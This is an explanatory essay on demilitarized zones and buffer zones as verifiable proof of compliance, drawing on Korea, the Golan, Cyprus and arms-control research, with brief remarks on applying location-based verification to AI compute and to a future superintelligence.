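# Demilitarized zones and separate domains as visible proof of compliance, from Antarctica to a superintelligence in space

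## What is a demilitarized zone, and what can staying out of a place show?

The Korean Demilitarized Zone is a strip of land about 250 km long and 4 km wide between North and South Korea. It dates from the armistice of 27 July 1953, which stopped the Korean War without a peace treaty. The Military Demarcation Line runs down its middle, and each army had to pull back 2 km from that line within 72 hours after the armistice took effect.

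The text, which the University of Southern California publishes as *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (1953), bars soldiers and civilians from crossing the line without permission from the Military Armistice Commission. Only people authorized by the commission and people who run civil administration and relief in the zone may enter it, and each side may have at most 1,000 of these administrators and relief workers inside at once. Police in the zone may carry only the arms that the commission prescribes.

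The armistice had the two enemies check compliance together, through a commission of ten senior officers, five from each side, with no chairman. Ten observer teams, also drawn equally from both sides, would investigate reported violations, and the senior officer on either side could send out some of them without the other's consent. A second body, the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, had officers from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia and dealt with matters outside the zone, such as the arrival of troops and weapons at the ports.

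Little of this survives. North Korea and China no longer take part in the armistice commission, according to Asia News Network's *Authority over DMZ access tests Seoul-United Nations Command coordination*, and the United Nations Command, which signed for the southern side, does the commission's work alone. Despite its name, that command answers to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (Yi, 2026, *UNC's future plan on NK mine blast issue under wraps*), so the inspector is now one of the belligerents. Its teams visit South Korean guard posts and use GPS to confirm the position of the markers on the zone's southern edge (Trembath, 2025, *Regular DMZ inspections support peace and stability on Korean Peninsula*). The neutral commission is down to five Swedish and five Swiss officers, plus two Poles who come about twice a year. The neutral commission has no contact with the North, according to the Swedish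 Armed Forces' *South Korea, NNSC*. Inspectors can walk the southern half of the zone but can only look across at the northern half.

Unauthorized entry is a breach whatever the intruder intended. On 21 September 2026, mines seriously injured three South Korean soldiers on a routine search south of the line. Investigators then found a live North Korean mine about 10 m south of the line, and the United Nations Command ruled that the armistice had been violated (Bahk, 2026, *UNC confirms armistice violation as military demands NK apology*). Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, replied that no North Korean soldier had crossed and that the South had staged the incident. The case against the North rested on the mine's position, so nobody needed to establish its purpose.

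Entry in force would be more serious, because it could be the start of an attack. An attacker has to cross the whole zone before the main fighting starts, which gives the defender time to prepare and some idea of where the attack will come. The political scientist Lindley (2000), in *Do Good Fences Make Good Neighbors?*, lists this among the main benefits of such zones. In Korea the time is short, since the zone is 4 km wide and vehicles moving at 40 km/h can cross it in six minutes. Lindley adds that breaking an agreed limit is itself a warning because it may signal hostile intent, although a state may also break a limit out of fear.

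### Zones, lines, buffer states and spheres

A demilitarized zone is an area in which an agreement forbids armed forces, weapons or military installations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Demilitarized zones*, gives four conditions that such an area normally meets:

- all combatants, mobile weapons and mobile military equipment have left
- nobody makes hostile use of the fixed installations that remain
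- neither the authorities nor the population commit hostile acts
- all activity linked to the military effort has stopped

Police may stay to keep order. Of the definition's requirements, only the departure of soldiers and weapons is purely a matter of location. The others concern conduct, so an inspector cannot confirm that they are met just by knowing who is in the zone.

A buffer zone is an area that separates two rivals' forces, often patrolled by a third party. A demarcation line is an agreed line that each side's forces or activity may not cross, whether or not it is a legal border. Korea has both, as well as a demilitarized zone, which the armistice itself describes as a buffer zone. The UN (2022) also puts buffer and demilitarized zones in a single category in its guidance on ceasefire mediation, and warns that the technical terms of ceasefires have no universally accepted definitions.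 The distinction is still useful, because "demilitarized" describes what may be in a place, while "buffer" describes where the place lies. Antarctica, for example, is demilitarized but does not lie between rival forces.

The choice of term can also matter politically. Kemp (2025) observes in *Drawing a line*, about a possible ceasefire in Ukraine, that "demilitarized zone" would imply a long-term division of the country, while "line of contact" suggests something lighter and more temporary.

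Many agreements add restricted areas beyond the empty strip. In Western Sahara, where a sand wall marks the ceasefire line between Morocco and the Polisario Front independence movement, the 1991 military agreement closed a 5 km strip to all armed forces. It also set up a 30 km area where firing weapons and reinforcing troops were banned, and beyond that an area where most routine military activity could continue. Kemp's proposal for Ukraine also sets several distances, and it keeps longer-range weapons farther back because an empty strip gives little protection against weapons that can fire over it. Troops would stay 7.5 km from the line, heavy artillery 50 km, multiple rocket launchers 75 km, and the longest-range rocket and missile systems 150 km.

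A demilitarized zone differs from two older ideas that sound similar, the buffer state and the sphere of influence. A buffer state is a whole country between rival powers that neither of them controls. It has its own government, usually its own army, and interests that may not suit either neighbour. Writers often call such countries buffer zones too, as Menon and Snyder do in *Buffer zones* when they ask whether Ukraine could serve as one between Russia and the West. A sphere of influence is closer to the opposite of a demilitarized zone, because it shuts out every outside power except its patron instead of shutting out both rivals. Menon and Snyder cite the British statesman Lord Curzon, who defined it as territory where "no exterior power but one may reassert itself".

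### How separations differ

Here, "separation" means any arrangement under which a party stays out of a defined place. Separations vary considerably in what they show about that party, and we can classify most of them by asking four questions.

*Is the rule imposed or self-imposed?* If a defeated country keeps its army out of a province because the victors would otherwise march in, that shows something about the victors' strength and almost nothing about the country's own intentions. A separation is self-imposed when a party accepts it without being forced to, at least partly in order to be believed. Most real cases fall in between, because two tired armies bargained over them.

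A demilitarized zone can bind one side or both. If it binds both, the penalty for one army moving back in is that the other can too. A one-sided rule has no such penalty built in.

The rival may check compliance alone, or a joint commission or an outsider may do it. Outsiders can have access that is hard to replace. Lindley found that UN peacekeepers in Cyprus could walk up to suspicious construction in the buffer zone and establish what it was, which neither side could do on its own.

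*Is the bound party the weaker or the stronger?* This mainly affects what happens after a violation. A stronger party can punish a weaker one for breaking its promise to stay out, but if the stronger party breaks such a promise, the weaker one may see the breach clearly and have no good way to respond.

| Separation | How it arose | Whom it binds | Who checks | Strength of the bound party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
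| Rhineland, 1919 | The victors of the First World War imposed it | Germany | Allied occupation troops until 1930, then other states by their own means | Weaker |
| Korea, 1953 | The two sides bargained at the end of a stalemated war | Both sides | On paper a joint commission, in practice the United Nations Command in the south | Roughly matched |
| Antarctica, 1959 | States agreed to it in peacetime | All treaty members | Members inspect one another's stations | Strong and weak alike |
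| China–India frontier, 1962 | China announced a pullback after winning a short war | China | India, by its own means | Stronger |
| Cyprus, 1974 | Ceasefire lines left a gap after the Turkish invasion | Both sides | UN peacekeepers | Turkish side stronger |
| Western Sahara, 1991 | Each party signed a military agreement with the UN mission | Both sides | The UN mission | Morocco stronger, Polisario weaker |

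The well-known zones tend to follow a war, bind both armies, and have uniformed personnel patrolling between them. China's pullback of 1962 is the only one of the six in which the stronger party withdrew by its own announcement and left the weaker party to watch. Staying away would reveal the most about a party in this rare arrangement.

### What staying away can show

Verification means gathering and judging evidence about whether a party is keeping an agreement. Suppose a parent and a teenager agree that the teenager's phone will stay in the kitchen overnight. The parent verifies this by looking in the kitchen and judging whether the phone on the table is the one the teenager uses or an old handset.

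States get stuck on judging compliance at least as often as on gathering evidence. In June 2026, North Korea was putting up more fencing near the demarcation line, in plain view. *UNC, S. Korean gov't clash over NK's border activity* (Bahk, 2026) reports that South Korea's government considered this a violation of the armistice, while its ally, the United Nations Command, disagreed. Kemp and the UN guidance both advise negotiators to define their terms in a glossary and agree on maps before anyone withdraws. Kemp blames the lack of a common boundary for hampering the separation of forces under the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015 in eastern Ukraine.

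The commitment problem is the difficulty of believing a promise when whoever made it may later have both the power and a reason to break it. A homeowner who pays a builder the full price in advance faces this problem. The builder may sincerely intend to finish the job, but that intention offers little protection once the builder has the money and a better-paid job turns up. Inspecting the site every day would not help, because inspections show what the builder has done so far, and the homeowner is worried about next month. Likewise, an empty strip of land is evidence about today but doesn't show whether the strip will stay empty.

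One answer to this is a costly signal, an act that a party meaning to cheat would lose too much by performing. A long warranty on a washing machine is an example. A manufacturer of sound machines pays for few repairs, while a manufacturer of shoddy ones would go broke honouring the warranty, so offering it is evidence that the machines are sound. Let *b* be what a party gains from being believed and *c* what it loses by performing the act. The signal works only if *c* is smaller than *b* for the honest party and larger than *b* for the cheat. If the first condition fails, the honest party won't bother, and if the second fails, the cheat will perform the act too and observers will learn nothing. The second condition is harder to meet because a cheat can exploit the trust, and so may gain more from being believed than an honest party does.

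By this standard the Korean withdrawal was a weak signal. An army planning an attack loses some surprise and some good positions by pulling back 2 km, but its infantry can walk back in half an hour. Tearing down fortifications, or moving heavy weapons so far back that returning them would take days, handicaps an attacker much more than a 2 km withdrawal does, and an honest defender only somewhat more.

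Kemp uses "costly signals" more loosely, to mean first moves that put whoever makes them at risk and leave whoever fails to reciprocate worse off. One example is a halt to attacks on ports. Such a halt may well help to start talks, but it is poor evidence of intentions, since a government that planned to resume its offensive in the spring could order it almost as easily as one that wanted peace.

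For any separation, we can ask whether others can see that it is kept and whether anything keeps it in force. A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the other. UN troops stood between Egypt and Israel until 1967, when Egypt asked them to leave. Everybody could see the arrangement ending, and Lindley argues that the request helped Israel prepare for war, but only Egypt's consent had kept the troops there. Korea is closer to the reverse. Inspections were hard to carry out from the start, above all in the North, and the United Nations Command cancelled the armistice's provisions on supervision as early as 1956, according to Jonsson (2006). Yet the NNSC's *2026 Joint Statement by Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission Member States* (2026) still describes the armistice as the only legally binding instrument against hostilities on the peninsula. The two armies have stayed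 apart for 73 years, and the quality of the inspections was not the main reason.

The same two questions apply to a superintelligence, meaning an AI system or group of AI systems far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Humans may be unable to follow its reasoning well enough to judge its intentions, but they might still be able to observe where its machines are.

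## Why is absence from a place easier to check than good conduct inside it?

Suppose one agreement bans all tanks from a strip of land, while another allows them there unless they are used to prepare an attack. A clear photograph of a tank in the strip is enough to prove a violation of the first agreement. Under the second, the tank's owner can say that the crew is training, and an observer would have to know the crew's orders to contradict that.

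A rule about place is easier to check because observers can see where something is, but usually not what it is for. Even an outright ban on a type of weapon may be hard to check. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from having any land-based missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 km. The United States later accused Russia of breaking the treaty with the 9M729 missile. Russian officials did not deny having the missile, but they insisted that it could fly no farther than 500 km. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) suggested that they show it to American experts, who could examine features such as the size of its fuel tanks.

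Russia had its own complaint about American launchers in Romania. On ships, this type of launcher can fire both defensive interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. According to Russia Matters, the United States answered that the launchers on land could not fire Tomahawks without different software and other changes, but Russia was not convinced. Both governments knew where the launchers were but disagreed about what they could fire. A ban on all missile launchers in Romania would have avoided this dispute, but the United States would have lost its missile defence site there.

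Broader bans often rule out useful civilian activity too. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that the great powers between the world wars could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody would then have had to tell a military lorry from a commercial one, but the economic loss might have been too great.

A soldier seen over the line may have been lost, and his government may deny that he was there at all, as North Korea did over the mine of September 2026. Fortna (2004), in *Interstate Peacekeeping*, argues that peacekeepers are useful in such disputes as neutral referees, since an attacker has every reason to claim that the other side started it. A government can also respond to a small incident by complaining formally to the peacekeepers, instead of ignoring it or shooting back.

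### Zero and other numbers

The 1974 disengagement agreement between Israel and Syria created an 80 km strip on the Golan Heights that neither army may enter, so observers who see a single soldier there have found a violation. In the belt next to it, each army may keep up to 6,000 soldiers, 75 tanks and 36 short-range artillery pieces. These limits are harder to check. UN observers visit about 500 positions every two weeks, but they have to ask the local commander how many soldiers he has, and they count only the weapons they can see. Several people told Lindley that the Israelis moved weapons forward for exercises between visits.

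A total ban is much easier to check than a numerical limit, even when the observers are equally good. Suppose they have a 50% chance of spotting each tank, independently of the others, and an army has five tanks too many. If the limit is zero, they need to see only one of the five to prove a violation, and they have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of doing so. If the limit is 75 and the army has 80, they must see at least 76. On average they would see 40, and their chance of seeing 76 or more is practically zero. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) described the ease of checking a total ban as a major advantage of the INF Treaty, under which the mere existence of a weapon was a violation.

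A limit of zero makes a violation easier to spot, but it can also make a missed violation more dangerous. Coe and Vaynman argue that an agreement limiting a technically capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one limiting it to none, because a secret weapon changes the balance of power more when there are no others. Five tanks in an empty strip won't decide a war, so for tanks a limit of zero mostly helps. If a single intruder could do decisive harm, observers would need a very high chance of finding it.

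Numerical limits are easier to check when both sides stay well below them. Observers on the Golan typically counted about 2,000 soldiers where the agreement allowed 6,000, and equipment was at 40 to 60% of the permitted level. A counting error of a few hundred soldiers therefore didn't matter.

### Checking without going inside

Inspectors who enter a base to look for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is rare. In their account, a workable deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the chance of catching a cheat must be high enough to deter cheating. The security requirement is that the monitoring side must not learn so much from inspections that it would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the two sides won't reach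 a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

They express the transparency requirement as an inequality. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, a state has no reason to arm in secret when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal creates, which a state loses if it is caught cheating or its new weapons become known. *G* is what the state gains from having the weapons, compared with being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. With invented values of 10 for *S*, 40 for *G* and 1 for *k*, τ must be at least 22% if the attempt has a 10% chance of success per period, and at least 63% if that chance is 20%. So the faster a state could arm, the better the monitoring has to be,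 but it never has to be perfect, because the state also benefits from the deal.

The naval treaties signed in Washington and London between the wars limited battleships without providing for inspections. Shipyards built these huge ships in the open over several years, and the British Admiralty judged that they could be counted without inspections. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspections, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. The Allies had successfully carried out such inspections in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept them at home. Foreign inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

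Iraq faced a more dangerous version of the problem in the 1990s. To be sure Iraq had no forbidden weapons, inspectors needed access to the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and to the security office that both concealed weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

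Coe and Vaynman write about arms rather than places, but their argument supports separation. An observer can confirm that a strip of land is empty without entering anyone's barracks, so better monitoring of the strip gives away few secrets. However, the observer learns nothing about the barracks. An army can stay out of the strip and double in size behind it, and if its neighbour fears this, inspectors will have to go inside.

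*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that the same trade-off applies to AI. Data centres are fairly easy to find because they are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips can serve permitted and forbidden purposes. To check whether a training run stayed within an agreed limit, a monitor might need data on chip use, network traffic and the work itself, which could reveal how a laboratory develops its models. Better analysis of that data would help to detect violations, but it would also reveal more secrets. A rule about where chips may be would avoid much of this difficulty, because an inspector would only have to check that there were none in the forbidden place.

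### Lines that both sides recognise

A clear line makes disputes over what counts as a violation less likely. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) studied how people with partly opposed interests settle on the same outcome. People dividing $100 without communicating, for example, can settle on half each. Schelling called such conspicuous solutions focal points, and argued that they matter even when people can talk, because each side needs a stopping place that it expects the other to accept. An army that retreats to a river can stop there, and its enemy will expect it to make a stand. If it retreats farther, there may be no other place where anyone would expect it to stop.

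The same reasoning favours a complete ban over a partial one. The two sides in the Second World War largely refrained from using poison gas in battle, although they had never negotiated the terms in detail. A rule of "no gas" spared them from having to settle how much gas was allowed, where and against whom. Similarly, the United States could show that it meant to stay out of the ground war in Indochina by giving the French equipment but no troops. If it had sent a few troops, it would have struggled to convince anyone that more wouldn't follow.

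Schelling returned to the subject in *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts. If a government uses a nuclear weapon on one exceptional target, he asks, won't it find a second target almost as compelling, and then a third? Encroachment, meaning violation by steps that are each too small to provoke a response, can wear away a numerical limit in this way. If the limit is zero, the first step visibly breaks it.

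Schelling's argument is about where to look for limits, and he did not claim that limits found this way are likely to hold. He also expected focal points to matter less once the parties could communicate. Even a sharp line leaves some questions open, such as whether new fencing beside it is a violation.

### Width, speed and warning

Warning time is the time between the detection of a crossing and the moment it can do harm. Let *w* be the width of the empty strip, *v* the intruder's speed and *d* the delay before anyone notices the crossing. If the harm begins at the far side, then

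warning time = *w*/*v* − *d*

The defender also needs time *r* to respond, so the strip gives enough warning only if *w*/*v* − *d* − *r* is above zero. The table assumes that detection takes 5 minutes and the response another 15.

| Intruder | Width of strip | Crossing time | Time left after detection and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground force at 20 km/h | 4 km | 12 minutes | None: the response is 8 minutes late |
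| Ground force at 20 km/h | 200 km | 10 hours | 9 hours 40 minutes |
| Missile at 1 km/s | 200 km | 200 seconds | None: the response is almost 17 minutes late |

With those delays, a strip would have to be about 7 km wide to give enough warning of the ground force and 1,200 km wide for the missile. The narrowest point matters most because an attacker can choose where to cross. The empty strip on the Golan ranges in width from 300 m to 15 km, so a column moving at 20 km/h would need 54 seconds to cross it at the narrowest point and 45 minutes at the widest.

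Slow detection can use up all the warning time that distance provides. If observers visit a position every two weeks, a tank that arrives just after they leave can stay for almost two weeks before they see it. Fortna argues that timely detection is necessary for any ceasefire that relies on each side to respond to the other's violations, because a defender must be able to respond before it is overrun. Daley applies the same test to AI. If monitors discover a forbidden training run only after somebody has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

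Rivals could easily learn of a new battleship in time to respond because battleships took years to build. A rival who heard about one six months into construction still had most of the building time left.

### What a search that finds nothing proves

One sighting can prove a violation, but empty searches, however many, can only lower the probability that there is one. How much they lower it depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that a search finds a violation if there is one.

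Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a party is cheating, and we carry out a search that has an 80% chance of detecting a violation. In 1,000 such cases, the party would be cheating in 100, and the search would catch 80 of them and miss 20. It would also find nothing in the 900 honest cases. Of the 920 searches that find nothing, 20 miss a violation, so finding nothing lowers our estimate of the chance of cheating from 10% to about 2%. In general, if the prior chance of cheating is *p* and the detection probability is *q*, the chance after a search that finds nothing is *p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*).

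Now suppose the party hides its cheating well enough to cut the detection probability to 20%. The search misses 80 of the 100 cheats, and the chance of cheating after an empty search is 80 in 980, or about 8%, which is barely below the 10% we started with. Seven independent searches would have a combined detection probability of 79%. But cheating that is hidden well enough to escape the first search will often escape the later ones too, so repeating the search may help much less than that.

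American intelligence on Iraq suffered from this problem. Coe and Vaynman recount that in 2002 analysts concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had concealed its programmes well in the past, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them. Their reasoning was defensible. If there is a 70% chance that a programme exists, and a search would detect it 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 65%. The analysts' starting assumption was wrong, and weak searches could do little to correct it.

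The calculation leaves out false alarms, as does Coe and Vaynman's main model. But they note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state might be punished despite complying.

A government must also decide how much doubt to accept, and the calculation cannot settle that. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but according to Daley, neither number came from a technical expert, and each reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty was tolerable. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have required intrusive inspections.

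### What staying out costs

Staying away can also signal commitment because the party gives something up, but only if it had a use for the place. If a landlocked country with no navy promised to keep warships out of the Arctic, others would learn nothing from its compliance.

The place must also be worth more to a cheat than to an honest party. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to the honest party and 15 to the cheat. If the place is a desert worth 1 to either, both will give it up and observers will learn nothing. If it is farmland worth 12 to either, only the cheat will give it up. If it is a road an invasion would have to take, worth perhaps 4 to the honest party and 20 to the cheat, only the honest party will give it up, so doing so is a useful signal.

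Real concessions are harder to interpret as evidence of a state's intentions. In 1974 Israel gave up the contested Golan town of Quneitra, which became part of a demilitarized zone under Syrian administration. Israel lost territory, but it also kept the main Syrian army out of the land it was leaving, and Lindley attributes the agreement mainly to self-interest and American diplomacy. Accepting close monitoring may be better evidence of peaceful intentions than giving up land. Fortna argues that a state waiting for a chance to attack will be less willing to accept intrusive peacekeepers than one with more benign aims.

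Separation can be worth having even if it doesn't reveal intentions. An army that stays out of a demilitarized strip only because it never wanted the land would still have to cross the boundary if its plans changed.

### When absence is easy to check

Absence is easiest to check under four conditions:

- The place is mostly empty. Syrian civilians may live in the Golan strip, and shepherds with their sheep account for 99% of the violations there, so observers spend much of their time on people who threaten nobody. Antarctica, where treaty members inspect one another's stations, has far less ordinary activity to sort through.
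- The forbidden objects are large and easy to recognise. Satellites could monitor missiles in fixed silos reliably, but INF missiles were smaller and could move at night on mobile launchers. Biological weapons are worse still, since the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent.
- Observers have sensors that the other side does not control. In 1974 the United States agreed to fly a U-2 spy plane over the Golan every week and share the photographs with both Israel and Syria, but Syria could not rely on American impartiality in a crisis. Both armies came to trust their own intelligence more than the UN's inspections. In space, an observer might look for the heat that working machines give off.
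- Doing harm requires being there. North Korea got round the Korean zone by bombing an airliner and sending submarines south, and observers on the demarcation line could truthfully have reported that nobody had crossed it.

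## Do demilitarized zones keep the peace?

Ceasefires with a complete demilitarized zone between the armies have usually lasted, but it is less clear how much the zones contributed. *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) gives the usual argument that keeping forces apart makes both deliberate attacks and accidental clashes less likely. The evidence is stronger for accidental clashes than for deliberate attacks.

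### Counting ceasefires

The best-known statistical evidence comes from Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) and her book *Peace Time* (2004), which examine why some ceasefires between states last for decades and others collapse at once. Her data cover 48 ceasefires in wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. Each case is a pair of states, so the Korean armistice counts four times, with the United States and South Korea each paired with China and with North Korea. A ceasefire counts as failed if the same two states fight another full-scale war, and 21 of the 48 had failed by the start of 1998.

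Counting failures would not distinguish a ceasefire that collapsed after three weeks from one that collapsed after 20 years. Fortna therefore used hazard analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. The hazard is the chance that war breaks out in the next short period, given that peace has lasted until now. A ceasefire that still holds when the study period ends counts as having lasted at least until then. The Korean armistice, for example, counts as at least 44 years of peace.

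The results are hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that a factor doubles the risk of war at any given moment, and a ratio of 0.75 means that it cuts the risk by a quarter. A factor with a hazard ratio of *r* changes the probability that a ceasefire lasts for some period from *S* to *S*ʳ. For example, if a ceasefire would otherwise have a 50% chance of lasting 20 years, a measure with a hazard ratio of 0.15 would raise that chance to about 90% (0.5^0.15 ≈ 0.90).

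Some ceasefires are much harder to keep than others, so Fortna controlled for how decisively the war had ended, how destructive it had been, how evenly matched the two states were, and several other conditions. Stronger agreements were still associated with longer peace, and she named four measures that made a difference: demilitarized zones, peacekeeping, explicit guarantees by outside powers, and joint commissions for settling disputes.

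The distance between troops seems to have mattered a great deal. Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*, report from her book that peace almost always lasted when at least 2 km separated the two sides. Peace broke down in every case with only a limited or partial zone. After the war of 1965, Indian and Pakistani troops were less than 30 yards apart in some places, and the two countries fought again in 1971.

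The difference is large, but it rests on few cases, and Fortna advises caution for that reason. Four of the pairs that kept their distance and stayed at peace come from Korea, so they are hardly independent evidence. The distances also date from a period when fewer armies had long-range drones and missiles. Charap and colleagues think a zone in Ukraine might have to be much wider than past ones.

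Zones also tend to come with other measures, which makes their separate effect hard to estimate. When Fortna added zones and arms limits to her analysis of peacekeeping, the estimated effect of peacekeepers stayed the same but became less certain. In some versions of the analysis, it was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

### Why the raw figures mislead

Fortna's study of peacekeepers shows that a simple comparison can be badly misleading, because the UN and other organisations may send peacekeepers mostly to places where peace is already fragile. War resumed after 53% of the ceasefires with peacekeepers and only 21% of those without, which makes peacekeepers appear to increase the risk of war. Fortna compares this to the way high-crime neighbourhoods get more police.

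Her list of cases allows a rough check. If we separate the Arab–Israeli wars from the rest, most of the difference disappears.

| Ceasefires | With peacekeepers | War resumed | Without peacekeepers | War resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab–Israeli | 17 | 15 (88%) | 2 | 1 (50%) |
| All others | 17 | 3 (18%) | 12 | 2 (17%) |
| Total | 34 | 18 (53%) | 14 | 3 (21%) |

Arab–Israeli wars account for 15 of the 18 failures with peacekeepers. One truce, which began in July 1948 and collapsed three months later, counts as five of them because Israel was fighting five states. Outside this conflict, war resumed about equally often with and without peacekeepers.

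Even this comparison understates how much peacekeepers help, because many of the wars without them ended in a clear victory, such as Britain's over Argentina in 1982, and peace tends to last after a clear victory anyway. Peacekeepers more often went where the fighting had ended in a draw. Once Fortna controlled for this and other differences, the risk of renewed war was more than 85% lower when peacekeepers were present. The reduction was about 85% for unarmed monitors and 90% for armed forces, and the size of the mission made no measurable difference.

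Researchers can't control for a government's intentions because they can't measure them. A government that plans to attack next year has good reason to refuse a wide zone, so accepting one may be a sign of peaceful intentions rather than a cause of peace. This would make zones look more effective than they are. But Fortna found in *Peace Time* that states usually put more effort into keeping the peace where it is hardest to keep, which would make zones look less effective than they are. We don't know which bias is larger.

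A standard way around this problem is to find something that makes peacekeepers more likely to arrive but doesn't otherwise affect whether peace lasts. Fortna had no such variable, because most things that bring peacekeepers to a conflict also affect whether peace lasts there.

Following the same two countries over time gives a little evidence about whether observers help keep the peace. After El Salvador and Honduras fought in 1969, the Organization of American States sent 33 observers but withdrew nearly all of them within six months. Clashes broke out again, the observers returned, and things calmed down. The organisation ended the mission in 1971, although both governments wanted it to stay. Serious fighting followed in 1976, and observers came back. Fortna reads this as evidence that they helped. However, they returned when the fighting was at its worst, so some of the calm might have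 followed without them.

### Other tests

Charap and colleagues describe several other statistical studies. Mattes (2008) examined 125 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995 and also found that demilitarized zones were often associated with stable peace. Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008) expanded Fortna's data to 188 ceasefires between 1914 and 2001 and found that on-site verification and aerial surveillance affected how long peace lasted, but the overall strength of an agreement did not.

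The finding of Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter is weaker evidence against demilitarized zones than it appears, because they combined many features of an agreement into one score. Some of those features may be useless or harmful. Fortna, for example, found that continued mediation by outsiders was associated with a higher risk of another war. Even if zones help keep the peace, a combined score may not show it.

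Werner and Yuen (2005) raise a more serious objection, using Fortna's 48 cases. They argue that a state will go back to war if it expects fighting to win it better terms, whatever the ceasefire says. They also found that ceasefires made under outside pressure were more likely to fail, since the pressure usually fades and the terms may not reflect what either side could win by fighting. If they are right, a demilitarized zone can help two states that would both rather keep the peace, but can do little to stop a state that thinks it would win.

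### Small incidents and planned wars

Lindley reached a similar conclusion by comparing zones in several countries. He found little sign that zones affect decisions to go to war, but found that they can prevent and contain small incidents. They are most useful in what he calls the "Goldilocks" range of tension, where neither side is set on attacking but soldiers still provoke each other.

Lindley's clearest example was Cyprus. In the 1990s, about 1,200 UN peacekeepers dealt with around 1,000 incidents a year in and along the buffer zone, including insults, slingshots, unauthorised building and gunfire. They calmed most incidents by standing between the two sides, persuading the people involved, or threatening to report them to their commanders. Incidents were more common where the zone was narrow. Lindley suggested a width of three miles (about 5 km), which would put each side out of range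 of the other's snipers.

A demilitarized area can also give its neighbours something new to fight over. After 1949, Israel claimed sovereignty over the demilitarized areas between itself and Syria, while Syria insisted that the question was still open. The two sides clashed there over farming and Israeli engineering works, according to Fortna. UN observers often restored calm.

Lindley compares each incident to a spin of a roulette wheel with war as one possible result. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 incidents a year and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a war. The chance of war is then about 1% a year and 39% over 50 years. If a wide zone with active peacekeepers cut the yearly risk by 90%, the chance over 50 years would fall to about 5%. A zone might therefore prevent a war even if it could never stop a planned invasion.

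How much this helps depends on how often wars grow out of small incidents, which Lindley doesn't settle. Fortna's cases include both planned attacks and fighting that grew out of skirmishes. Egypt and Syria planned their attack on Israel in 1973, and Pakistan decided to send guerrillas into Indian-held Kashmir in 1965. But on the border between China and Vietnam, where there were no peacekeepers, years of skirmishes after the 1979 war grew into renewed fighting that killed about 3,000 people.

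Fortna and Lindley agree that peacekeepers cannot stop a determined attacker, but they disagree about how much credit peacekeepers deserve when nobody attacks. The Golan stayed quiet even while Israel and Syria fought in Lebanon in 1982. Fortna credits the UN force, whereas Lindley thinks neither side wanted a war there anyway.

Some critics argue that buffer zones prolong conflicts, because rivals who no longer fear war have less reason to negotiate. Cyprus is the usual example. Lindley sees some logic in this but thinks that removing the peacekeepers would be much more likely to cause a war than a settlement. The two sides might start by fighting over the buffer zone itself, which covers about 3% of the island.

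### Disagreements about the word "buffer"

Scholars disagree partly because they use one term for different things. *The Futility of Buffer Zones in International Politics* (Beehner and Meibauer) treats buffer zones broadly, as tools of conflict management, outside intervention and power politics. Fortna's result concerns only an empty strip between two armies that have agreed to stop fighting. Such strips could have a good record even if buffer zones in general have a poor one. *Buffer Zones and International Rivalry* (Atzili and Kim, 2023) makes another distinction, between internal and external ways of separating rivals geographically.

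Buffer states, which Menon and Snyder also call buffer zones, need quite different things to succeed. An essay in Boston Review attributes Switzerland's success to its mountains, capable army, effective government and strict neutrality. Austria depended on foreign help, including nearly a billion dollars from the Marshall Plan, and on other countries recognising its neutrality. Finland had shown that it would fight hard, and neither side in the Cold War had enough to gain from forcing a change. By comparison, Ukraine looked unreliable in 2017 because of its corrupt politics, weak economy, open terrain and poorly organised army.

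Most of these conditions don't apply to a demilitarized strip, which has no army or economy of its own. The Finnish case is the most relevant because a strip is also safer when neither neighbour would gain much by entering it.

Governments sometimes use "buffer zone" to mean the opposite of a demilitarized zone. Good Authority, a political science website, points out that Israeli forces were to occupy the "buffer zones" in a ceasefire agreement between Israel and Hamas. Such a zone may protect the army that holds it, but it doesn't separate the two sides, and Fortna's findings give no reason to expect it to keep the peace.

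The disagreement is about whether a zone helps keep the peace or whether peace depends only on what the two sides already want. Sinai is a good test case because Egypt and Israel have tried several arrangements on the same land.

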